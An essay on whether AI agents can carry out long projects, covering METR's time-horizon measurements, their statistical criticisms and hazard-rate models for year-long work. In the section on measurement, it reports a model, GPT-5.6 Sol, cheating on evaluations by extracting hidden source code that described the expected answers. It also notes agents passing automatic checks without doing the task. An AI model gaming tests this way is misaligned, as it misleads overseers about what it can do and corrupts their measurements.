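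The usual remedy for agents' lack of lasting memory is to have them take notes. This works rather well in programming, where most of what matters is already text. Even there, Patel found that a coding agent would often undo an improvement the two had worked out together, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for it. Notes contain only what someone thought to record, and much of what an experienced employee knows about an organisation, such as whose objections will actually stop a project, may never be written down.

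Agents could keep far better records than people, because they cost less and don't tire of the work. To test whether good records are enough to carry on a long project, a firm could give the complete records of a half-finished one to an agent and to a skilled outsider, and have each continue it. If both struggle, the records are inadequate, but if only the agent does, it lacks something the outsider has.

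Long work also depends on noticing one's own errors. Chen and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably correct their reasoning without some outside check. In Redwood Research's trials on large software projects, agents often made mistakes that were obvious to a person who knew little about the project, and tended to treat the work as finished too early. The best remedy so far is to have the agent write tests and keep fixing whatever fails them, so that it can recover from most mistakes. This helps less when nobody can write a good test. Researchers could measure how well agents notice their own errors by having them grade their work before an expert does, then checking how often the two grades agree.

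The hardest ability to replace may be judgment about what is worth doing. Redwood Research thinks that AI's judgment is improving substantially more slowly than its general skill as an agent. In one task, its agents had to improve something in AI research that experts had already optimised. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They were poor at finding ideas and at deciding how long to spend on each, and mostly tried small adjustments. Redwood Research partly made up for bad choices by having agents do projects much more thoroughly, including a lot of low-value work. That is reasonable when the extra work costs little, but running a clinical trial more thoroughly doesn't help if it is testing the wrong drug.

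Judgment is also hard to test. Researchers could ask agents and experts to choose between projects, then fund all the projects and see whose choices turned out better, but that could take years. Using past decisions would be faster, but their outcomes may be in a model's training data.

### Splitting long projects into short ones

If people can break long projects into short tasks, AI may not need most of these abilities. Cotra, who now works at METR, makes this case most fully in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), arguing that work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people couldn't usefully split up the lines of code in a one-hour bug fix, because each change depends on everything before it. But in a month-long project, one person can build the checkout page of an online shop while another builds the inventory system. A project that would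 take one person years nearly always has milestones and a team.

In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Some would spend their 80 hours dividing up the work, others would do the pieces, and they would share information through written records. Success on 80-hour tasks would then predict success on very long projects, provided that the agents could divide up the project within 80 hours.

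Cotra doubts that dividing a project into separate tasks will fully work, because people on a project benefit from a shared understanding of the whole that the task list leaves out. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding to complete it might itself take two months. She still thinks the approach could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. In the discussion of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one commenter expects splitting to add only modest overhead for such tasks, much less than when workers get only tiny pieces.

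Astral Codex Ten suggests that the average employee may stay at an AI company for less than a year. If so, a chain of people can do valuable work even if none of them stays long. But these people overlap, so a new employee can ask colleagues why the team made an odd choice two years ago, and the founders may still be there. The example would be stronger if the whole staff left at once every few months and the next group had only the files.

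Many fast copies of an AI would shorten the parts of a project that can be done in parallel, but not the follow-up period of a medical trial. Copies of one model may also all make the same mistake, so Redwood Research suggests having different AIs write the tests. Extra effort may help AI less than it helps people. The AI Futures Project describes research in which people kept improving on hard tasks when they had more time, while AI scores levelled off on tasks beyond the model's time horizon.

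Researchers don't need better AI to test whether a long project can be split into short tasks. They could give a six-month project to one human team working normally, and the same project to a series of contractors who each work for two weeks and communicate only in writing. If the contractors finish at a tolerable extra cost, the project can be split into two-week tasks. If they fail, agents that are reliable for two weeks may well fail too, unless they can keep much better records than the contractors did.

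## Measuring AI by how long tasks take people

Any plan to divide a long project among AI agents depends on how long a task one agent can finish. METR has published measurements of this since March 2025. Its chart of time horizons is probably the most influential evidence that AI is moving from short tasks to long ones, and it has attracted plenty of criticism.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

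One ordinary benchmark can't track AI progress for many years, because AI systems soon get nearly everything right. As Second Thoughts explains, no single benchmark was easy enough to register the abilities of GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and ordered the tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The easiest set has 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, has problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours. Most of the other tasks come from a collection called HCAST and involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity.

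METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools that the agents get. According to the blog post *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*, the professionals earn extra for speed or success, and they fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run out of time after eight hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long rather than the two and a half an ordinary average would give. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

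An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program checks whether each attempt succeeded. An agent can sometimes pass this check without doing the task, so METR flags suspicious runs, and several people review them and correct the scores.

The last step is to fit a curve for each AI system. In METR's original version, the probability of success p depends on the human time t like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

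The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A larger α means a more capable system, and a larger β means that its odds fall faster as tasks get longer. The odds are even when t is 2^(α/β), so this is the 50% time horizon. At 80% the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is 1.39, so the 80% time horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

For a hypothetical system with α = 4.79 and β = 0.693, with time in minutes, every doubling of task length halves its odds of success.

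| Human time | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---:|---:|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This system has a 50% time horizon of two hours and an 80% time horizon of 30 minutes.

Some real curves are much flatter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Under METR's formula, doubling the length of a task cuts the model's odds of success by only about a third. A company that needs the model to succeed four times in five would have to limit it to tasks that take people about half an hour.

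Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, warns in a January 2026 METR note that the 80% figure isn't a fully independent estimate. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at short tasks.

A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on each task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find a similar pattern in the whole dataset. If METR's fitted probabilities were correct and the attempts were independent, all of a system's attempts at a task would end the same way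 about 60% of the time, but they do so 83% of the time. Running a failed task again therefore helps less than one might expect, and something besides length must make some two-hour tasks hard for AI.

The curve also doesn't explain why longer tasks are harder. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical problems and compares it with a curve on which the success rate falls exponentially as human time increases. Success would fall this way if every minute of a task carried the same risk of failure. The two methods rank the systems in nearly the same order and give roughly similar time horizons, so a good fit to METR's curve is weak evidence about how agents fail.

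### From seconds to a working week

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported the first results in March 2025. GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 50 minutes. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR attributed the agents' limits to difficulty stringing many steps together, since they mostly had the skills for single steps. It also said these systems couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's.

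In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, most of which were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on, and revised 53 others. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then remeasured 14 of the models. The table gives some of the 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
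|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so progress looked faster. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although both estimates used mostly the same AI systems. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The change is within the statistical uncertainty, but it suggests how much a reasonable choice of tasks can affect the measured speed of progress.

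The new suite soon had too few hard tasks to measure newer models precisely. To find where a model's success falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest ones, so the interval around its 12-hour estimate was very wide. Lee reports that David Rein of METR warned people to take the noise in the measurement seriously. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

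Cheating made the problem worse. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tried with the same basic harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports a horizon of 11.3 hours when such attempts count as failures, which is METR's normal rule, and more than 270 hours when they count as successes. Leaving them out removed data from some of the most informative tasks and made the estimate too uncertain to use. METR didn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The scoring rule alone changed this model's horizon by a factor of 24, while the whole increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 was about fivefold.

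By September, METR was relying on a few harder tests. It had ten working days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release and evaluated it on five tasks (METR, 2026). One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition in AI research and development.

METR updated the chart on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven months.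 The new doubling time of about 110 days falls between the two that METR calculated in January, which were 131 days for growth since 2023 and 89 days for growth since 2024. It looks more like a continuation of recent growth than a new acceleration.

### Does success on short tasks carry over to longer ones?

Within METR's suite, success on short tasks largely predicts success on long ones. METR's original formula gives each AI system its own slope β, so two systems that do equally well on ten-minute tasks could differ greatly on ten-hour ones. Alexander Barry, in work for METR, tried giving every system the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian compared how well the two versions predict results on tasks left out of the fit, and the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures. If systems do share a slope, a system's success rate at one task length determines its success rate at all others, so the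 better system on short tasks would also be better on long ones.

But that calculation requires very accurate short-task scores. Suppose two systems have the slope in the example above, and one succeeds at 98% of 15-minute tasks while the other succeeds at 99%. The formula gives them 50% horizons of about 12 and 25 hours, and predicts success rates of about 60% and 76% on eight-hour tasks. A few broken test items could easily create or hide a difference of one percentage point. So even if the formula is exactly right, a short benchmark on which every good system scores near 100% is a poor way to compare how well those systems would do on long work.

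Nguyen and Fithian's comparison also covers only task lengths that METR has tested. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four, so the fit could usually draw on the same system's results on other tasks of similar length. A harder test, closer to what forecasters need, would fit the curve only to tasks under an hour and check how well it predicts the results on tasks over eight hours.

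Nguyen and Fithian also asked whether equal steps in human time are equally hard for AI. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f, shared by all 26 AI systems in the data:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

If METR's assumption were right, f would be roughly straight throughout. It was roughly straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person 25 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 3. As a result, a system needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

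The flexible curve predicts left-out tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement comes from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the curve and the line nearly coincide. The re-analysis is a good reason to rethink how much AI improved in the GPT-4 era, but it doesn't much change the estimates for recent models.

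*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. The flat stretch is an example. Someone who says that AI ability is growing exponentially because the time horizon is growing exponentially assumes that every doubling is an equal improvement, but on METR's own tasks some doublings were much easier than others.

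The conversion into hours may be the weakest part of the chart. Nguyen and Fithian's second model also gives each AI system an ability score, estimated from which tasks it solves, that doesn't have to be converted into a length of time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected time horizons did. METR's chart is thus a good record of how systems compare on its suite. Calling a result "four hours" adds a claim about people, which depends on tasks that take people longer also being harder for AI.

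On METR's tasks, difficulty for AI does rise with human time overall. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated each task's difficulty from the pattern of AI successes and failures, and found that the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty. When it used the same relationship to predict human times on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the predictions accounted for only 45% of the variation, although more than nine in ten were within a factor of two of the recorded time.

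The longest tasks in the January suite take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the line stays straight beyond that. It might flatten again or become steeper, and nobody can tell which from the results on shorter tasks. If it flattens, agents that can do a week of work could soon do a month of it, but if it becomes steeper, years of improvement would add little to the horizon.

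### Criticisms of the human times

Witkin thinks METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. One of his complaints is that METR took its human times from a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Those credentials do little to show that they were typical, though they do show competence. Kwa says the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster.

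Other choices by METR affect the human times. An ordinary average of the successful attempts would raise the typical time by about 25%. METR ignores failed attempts, which often had irrelevant causes. Treating an eight-hour failure as a sign that the task takes more than eight hours would have increased its time estimates. But METR thinks its low-context times are probably too long for professionals in their own jobs.

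These errors can change a time horizon a lot, but they have much less effect on the long-run growth rate, which Kwa considers one of the paper's most important results. Going from GPT-2's two seconds to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes takes about 10.5 doublings. If METR had overestimated the times of the longer tasks by a factor of two, there would have been about 9.5 doublings, and each would have taken only about 10% longer than METR thought. Kwa says it also makes little difference to the growth rate whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

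The same mistake would be serious over a short period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, had horizons of 60 and 320 minutes on the January suite. That is a difference of 2.4 doublings. If the longer horizon were overestimated by a factor of two, the difference would be only 1.4 doublings, and the doubling time would be about 70% longer. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with raising this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025. METR had timed people on only 5 of the January suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates. The 3.6-month doubling time is therefore less certain than the seven-month one, although it is newer and covers longer tasks.

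Estimates of a single model's horizon are imprecise even if the human times are correct. Kwa said he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks, but Kwa still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. Estimates also vary with the software used to run the model on the tasks. On one set of tasks, METR measured a horizon of 122 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with METR's old software and 164 minutes with its new software.

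High reliability is even harder to measure. Some work is worth handing to an agent only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far less than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no system could score above 98%, and every system's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

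### Criticisms of the tasks

Witkin's other main complaint, that the tasks are unrealistic, is harder to answer. He quotes METR's admissions that automatic scoring leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments, and that few of its tasks require careful use of a limited resource. METR also found in its original paper that agents did worse on messier tasks.

Kwa describes two more ways the choice of tasks might mislead. First, METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might be able to do in one or two years. It tries to make them equally fair to people and AI, but could still end up with tasks that suit AI unusually well. The second problem is the overlap between training and testing, which also worries Sutskever. To avoid overestimating how well models do at real work, METR would have to build graded tasks that are more realistic than the ones AI companies use for training,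 which Kwa admits is hard.

Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from AI companies' internal records that the chart badly overstates the length of real tasks AI can do. But Witkin's "almost no evidence" seems too strong. Horizons on self-contained software tasks have risen from minutes to days, so it is reasonable to expect agents to manage somewhat longer tasks of the same kind next year. Some paid programming is fairly similar to these tasks. The chart is much weaker evidence about jobs where the goals change and other people have to agree on the result.

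Kwa also warns against assuming that automation grows in proportion to the horizon. Suppose an agent with twice the horizon needs a person's help half as often. Its remaining failures will probably be more complicated, so each could take the person longer to sort out. To measure how much time agents save, researchers would need to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the agent's work and doing parts of the job themselves.

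### Other kinds of work

METR has applied the same method outside software. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, where an agent works from what is on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model that could do five-hour software tasks could do visual computer tasks of three to eight minutes. METR attributes the shorter horizons partly to poor perception. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

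METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a long horizon in programming doesn't show that AI can do equally long work in other fields. The rates at which horizons grow are more similar across fields, so rapid growth in programming is some reason to expect growth elsewhere.

For some kinds of work, human time may not be a useful scale. METR found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor across a wide range of economically relevant tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark that attaches a price to each software task, OpenAI found no correlation between price and AI success, even though one would expect expensive tasks to take longer and therefore be harder for AI. Kwa says he still doesn't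 know why.

The horizon is misleading when success correlates only weakly with task length. If a system succeeds at 52% of one-minute tasks and 48% of ten-hour tasks, its 50% horizon lies somewhere in between, and a small improvement in the system could cause an enormous jump in the horizon, to more than ten hours. A forecaster should check how steeply success falls with length before taking a horizon in a new domain seriously.

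### Tasks that require judgment

The November update included tasks meant to test the judgment needed to automate AI research. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of them useful.

METR's ratings of models' ability to design evaluations had nevertheless improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Since none of the designs was useful, the bar was presumably lower than producing designs ready for METR to use. The success rate of zero would also be easier to interpret alongside the rate for human proposals, since researchers reject many of each other's ideas too.

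METR chose sensible graders, because the people who would have to use an evaluation are well placed to say whether they want it. But the graders were judging a design before anyone had built it or learned anything from it, and researchers sometimes reject good ideas and waste months on bad ones. In a stricter test, METR would build some designs written by models and some written by people, without saying which were which, and compare how much it learned from each.

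In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's September tests of Claude Opus 5.5 had included something similar, a dataset of conceptual arguments that already had ratings. Such ratings let researchers test judgment without an answer key, by checking how closely a model's assessments match those of careful human readers. The weakness is that a model could disagree with the readers and be right.

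Reading and rating a philosophical argument probably takes a person minutes, or perhaps an hour if the argument is difficult. The best models can now finish software tasks that take a person a week, so their poor performance on the arguments can't be due to length. If it reflects a general weakness in judgment, a long project would expose that weakness repeatedly, whenever somebody has to decide which of several plausible ideas to pursue. Some short tests of judgment might then predict success on long projects better than a much longer programming task does.

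But two tasks provide little evidence. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's move toward more creative evaluations, said much more work is needed. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. An improvement from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year is encouraging for AI developers, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from it.

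## Calculating long-task success from short-task success

A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, while the longest tasks in METR's January suite take people about 30 hours. So forecasters have to calculate a success rate for year-long projects from results on much shorter tasks. Reasonable methods give very different answers because they are based on different assumptions about how mistakes accumulate.

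### From one step to many

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p regardless of what happened before, and any mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes the task with probability p^n.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to work out how long a task an agent can complete. Setting p^n equal to the required success rate s and taking logarithms gives:

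n = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% success rate, n is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, 1 − p. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets a system complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed at 50% success |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

An improvement from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a benchmark score and is easy to miss on a short test. On a test of 100 questions, a system with 99% accuracy would get a perfect score 37% of the time.

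Sinha and colleagues conclude that short benchmarks can make progress look as if it is slowing when it isn't. If the error rate halves with each new model, scores might go from 99% to 99.5%, 99.75% and 99.875%. Each gain is half the size of the last, but each model can complete tasks about twice as long as its predecessor could. The formula also implies that an agent can complete only much shorter tasks if it has to be highly reliable. An agent with 99% accuracy per step can complete 69 steps half the time, but only one step if it has to succeed 99% of the time.

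The formula is hard to apply to most professional work, because nobody can say how many steps there are in a three-year project to build a new product.

### A half-life for AI agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord replaced steps with human time. He proposed that an agent has roughly the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, which is a constant hazard rate. If T is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

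S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

The chance of success halves each time a task gets longer by T, the 50% horizon, so T is a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. This would happen if a task consisted of many subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task. The calculation doesn't depend on how many subtasks there are, because six ten-minute subtasks carry the same total risk of failure as one hour-long subtask.

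On this model, the 80% horizon should always be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ord used an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Their ratio is 0.25, which is fairly close given how noisy the estimates are. Newer AI systems have fitted the model less well. The ratio was about 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour.

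Part of this gap may come from the way METR fits its curves. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry explains that the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few unexpected failures there flatten the whole curve. This lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When Barry counted all tasks under 15 minutes as successes for Claude Opus 4.6 and refitted the curve, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and the 50% horizon fell to nine hours. That brings the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon above 0.2. Errors in the human completion times probably lower the ratio as well.

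### Does the hazard fall during a task?

In January, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which medical researchers often use to study survival:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. When the hazard falls, an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and 0.37 for people.

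Ord therefore dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. With a k of 0.6, an agent would complete 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. With the k that Hamilton estimated for people, it would complete 41%. So an AI system and a person with the same 50% horizon could perform very differently on much longer work.

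But the hazard can seem to fall even when it is constant within every task. For example, if an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the rest, nearly all the attempts that haven't failed after five hours are on the second kind of task. Failures then become rarer, even though the agent hasn't become more reliable at any task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that tasks with different constant hazards can produce any of METR's logistic curves on which the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Tasks in which the hazard rises can produce the same curves.

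Zhao gets more information from METR's data by using repeated attempts at the same task. If the hazard is constant, the share of one-hour tasks that an agent completes on both of two attempts should equal the share of two-hour tasks of the same kind that it completes on a single attempt. The first share should be lower than the second if the hazard falls during a task, and higher if it rises.

None of the models showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. The results for the five strongest models in METR's original data suggested a rising one. The January data did too for most of the strongest models, but the evidence disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes that longer and shorter tasks have the same mix of difficulty, which these data can't confirm. The direction of the hazard is therefore unsettled, but Ord may have abandoned the constant hazard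 too soon. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) lengthened tasks directly and found that a constant hazard fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

### A 2,000-hour project

On METR's logistic curve, an agent that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of 12-hour tasks, roughly METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, has about a 5% chance of completing a 2,000-hour task. Its odds of success are four to one at one hour and even at 12 hours, so making a task twelve times longer divides the odds by four. The odds are therefore one to four at 144 hours and one to sixteen at 1,728 hours.

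With a constant hazard and the same 50% horizon, a 2,000-hour task lasts about 167 half-lives, so the agent's chance of completing it is 2^(−167), or about 1 in 10^50. A Weibull curve through both horizons gives a chance of about 1 in 1,300.

| Human time | Constant hazard | Weibull curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 94% | 80% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 18% | 35% | 37% |
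| 160 hours (a month) | 0.01% | 10% | 19% |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 1 in 10^50 | 0.08% | 5% |

The constant-hazard curve doesn't fit the 80% horizon, so a single hazard rate for all tasks is probably wrong for this agent. But the short-task results can't rule out a different constant hazard for each kind of task, and they don't show which of the other two curves is better. Up to 30 hours, those two curves differ by at most three percentage points. Telling them apart at 30 hours would take more than a thousand independent tasks of that length, far more than METR's January suite contains. Hamilton found that each curve fitted better for seven of the 14 AI models. At 2,000 hours, the two curves' predictions differ by a factor of about 70.

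The Weibull and logistic curves also differ at high success rates. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve.

Even if the logistic curve has the right shape, the 5% figure is sensitive to results on short tasks. Barry altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it had no failures on tasks under 15 minutes. Although the altered results are strictly better than the real ones, the curve fitted to them gives less than a 1% chance of success on a 2,000-hour project. Because doing better on short tasks can lower the estimate for year-long work, the method is not a good guide to such work.

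The two calculations still disagree for newer AI models. METR estimated in November that the best models had horizons of about a working week, or 40 hours. With that horizon and the same slope as before, the logistic curve gives about a 10% chance of success on the year-long project, while a constant hazard gives about 1 in 10^15.

The choice of curve also affects how quickly success on year-long projects would improve. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 40 hours to 2,000 in about 20 months, and every curve would then, by definition, give a 50% chance of success. On the logistic curve, success would rise gradually from 10% to 50%. With a constant hazard, agents would still fail more than 99% of year-long projects when their horizon reached 250 hours, about 11 months before they could complete half. So if the hazard is constant, years of almost complete failure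 would be weak evidence that success is far away.

The ranking of agents depends less on these assumptions. If all agents' success curves have the same shape, the agent with the longest 50% horizon has the best chance of success at every task length, but if the shapes differ, the ranking can change on longer tasks.

### Recovery and repeated errors

The step formula treats every mistake as fatal, but agents can repair some of them, and accounting for repairs raises the predicted success rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* illustrates this with a simple model. At each step, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. An agent that never repairs errors has an 11% chance of completing 100 steps without irreversible failure. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error at each step, that rises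 to 64%.

After five steps, however, the chances of success are 98.6% and 98.9%, so a short test would hardly distinguish the two agents. Length still matters for the agent that repairs its errors, whose chance of success falls to 1% by 1,000 steps.

How often real agents recover depends on whether they notice that something is wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that after a first mistake, 69.5% of runs never solved the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, an earlier message or observation contradicted the mistake, but the agents responded to it in only about one in eight of those cases. Because the sample included only failures, it doesn't show how often agents recover in general. In the simulated survival world of *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but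 did worse when no error message prompted them. Recovery should therefore help more in programming, where a failed test produces a message, than in business strategy, where a bad choice may look fine for a year.

Errors also tend to cluster. In the software runs that *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* analysed, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. Some of this clustering may occur because some tasks are hard and many of their steps go wrong.

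If a single mistake fails the whole task, an agent with a given average accuracy is more likely to finish a long task when its errors are grouped, because the same number of errors falls in fewer attempts. With those two rates, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. An agent would have an even chance of completing 14 steps without a mistake if those errors were independent, and about 22 steps if they were grouped.

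The effect reverses if isolated mistakes don't make a task fail but a long series of them does. Suppose five wrong steps in a row make the task fail. At the measured rates, a first error is followed immediately by four more 2.7% of the time. If errors were independent, this would happen about once in 190,000 times. A benchmark that resets after every question may not reveal this clustering, since the agent never has to continue from its own earlier mistake.

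*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability fell faster with task length than it would if errors were independent, and attributes this to correlated errors. Correlation alone can't explain that result if every error is fatal. Either the error rate must rise as the task goes on, or earlier errors must make recovery harder.

### Different kinds of work

Agents often succeed at a particular task on every attempt or fail on every attempt, so an average success rate combines work that suits them with work that doesn't. Accounting for these differences makes the predicted success rate on long projects higher than a single constant hazard would give. Suppose the agent has a half-life of 2,000 hours, about one working year, on one in ten year-long projects. It would complete half of those, or 5% of all year-long projects, even if it failed all the others. A company that knew which projects suited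 the agent could get a 50% success rate by giving it only those.

Variety within a project lowers the predicted chance of success. If a project includes 100 hours of work on which the agent has a half-life of five hours, its chance of finishing is at most one in a million, however good it is at the other 1,900 hours. Year-long projects probably contain more kinds of work than two-hour tasks do, so fewer of them will suit an agent throughout. Extending the logistic curve to 2,000 hours ignores this variety, which is a good reason to think 5% is too high for an agent working alone.

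### Checkpoints

A person who checks the work along the way can greatly improve the odds of success. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard and a half-life of 12 hours, and a reviewer examines each 12-hour piece and sends the bad ones back. Each piece takes two attempts on average. The project then needs twice as much work from the agent and about 330 reviews, but it will almost certainly succeed, whereas the unsupervised agent had a 1 in 10^50 chance. If the reviewer checked 40-hour pieces instead, the agent would have to do much more work, because each piece would take about ten attempts.

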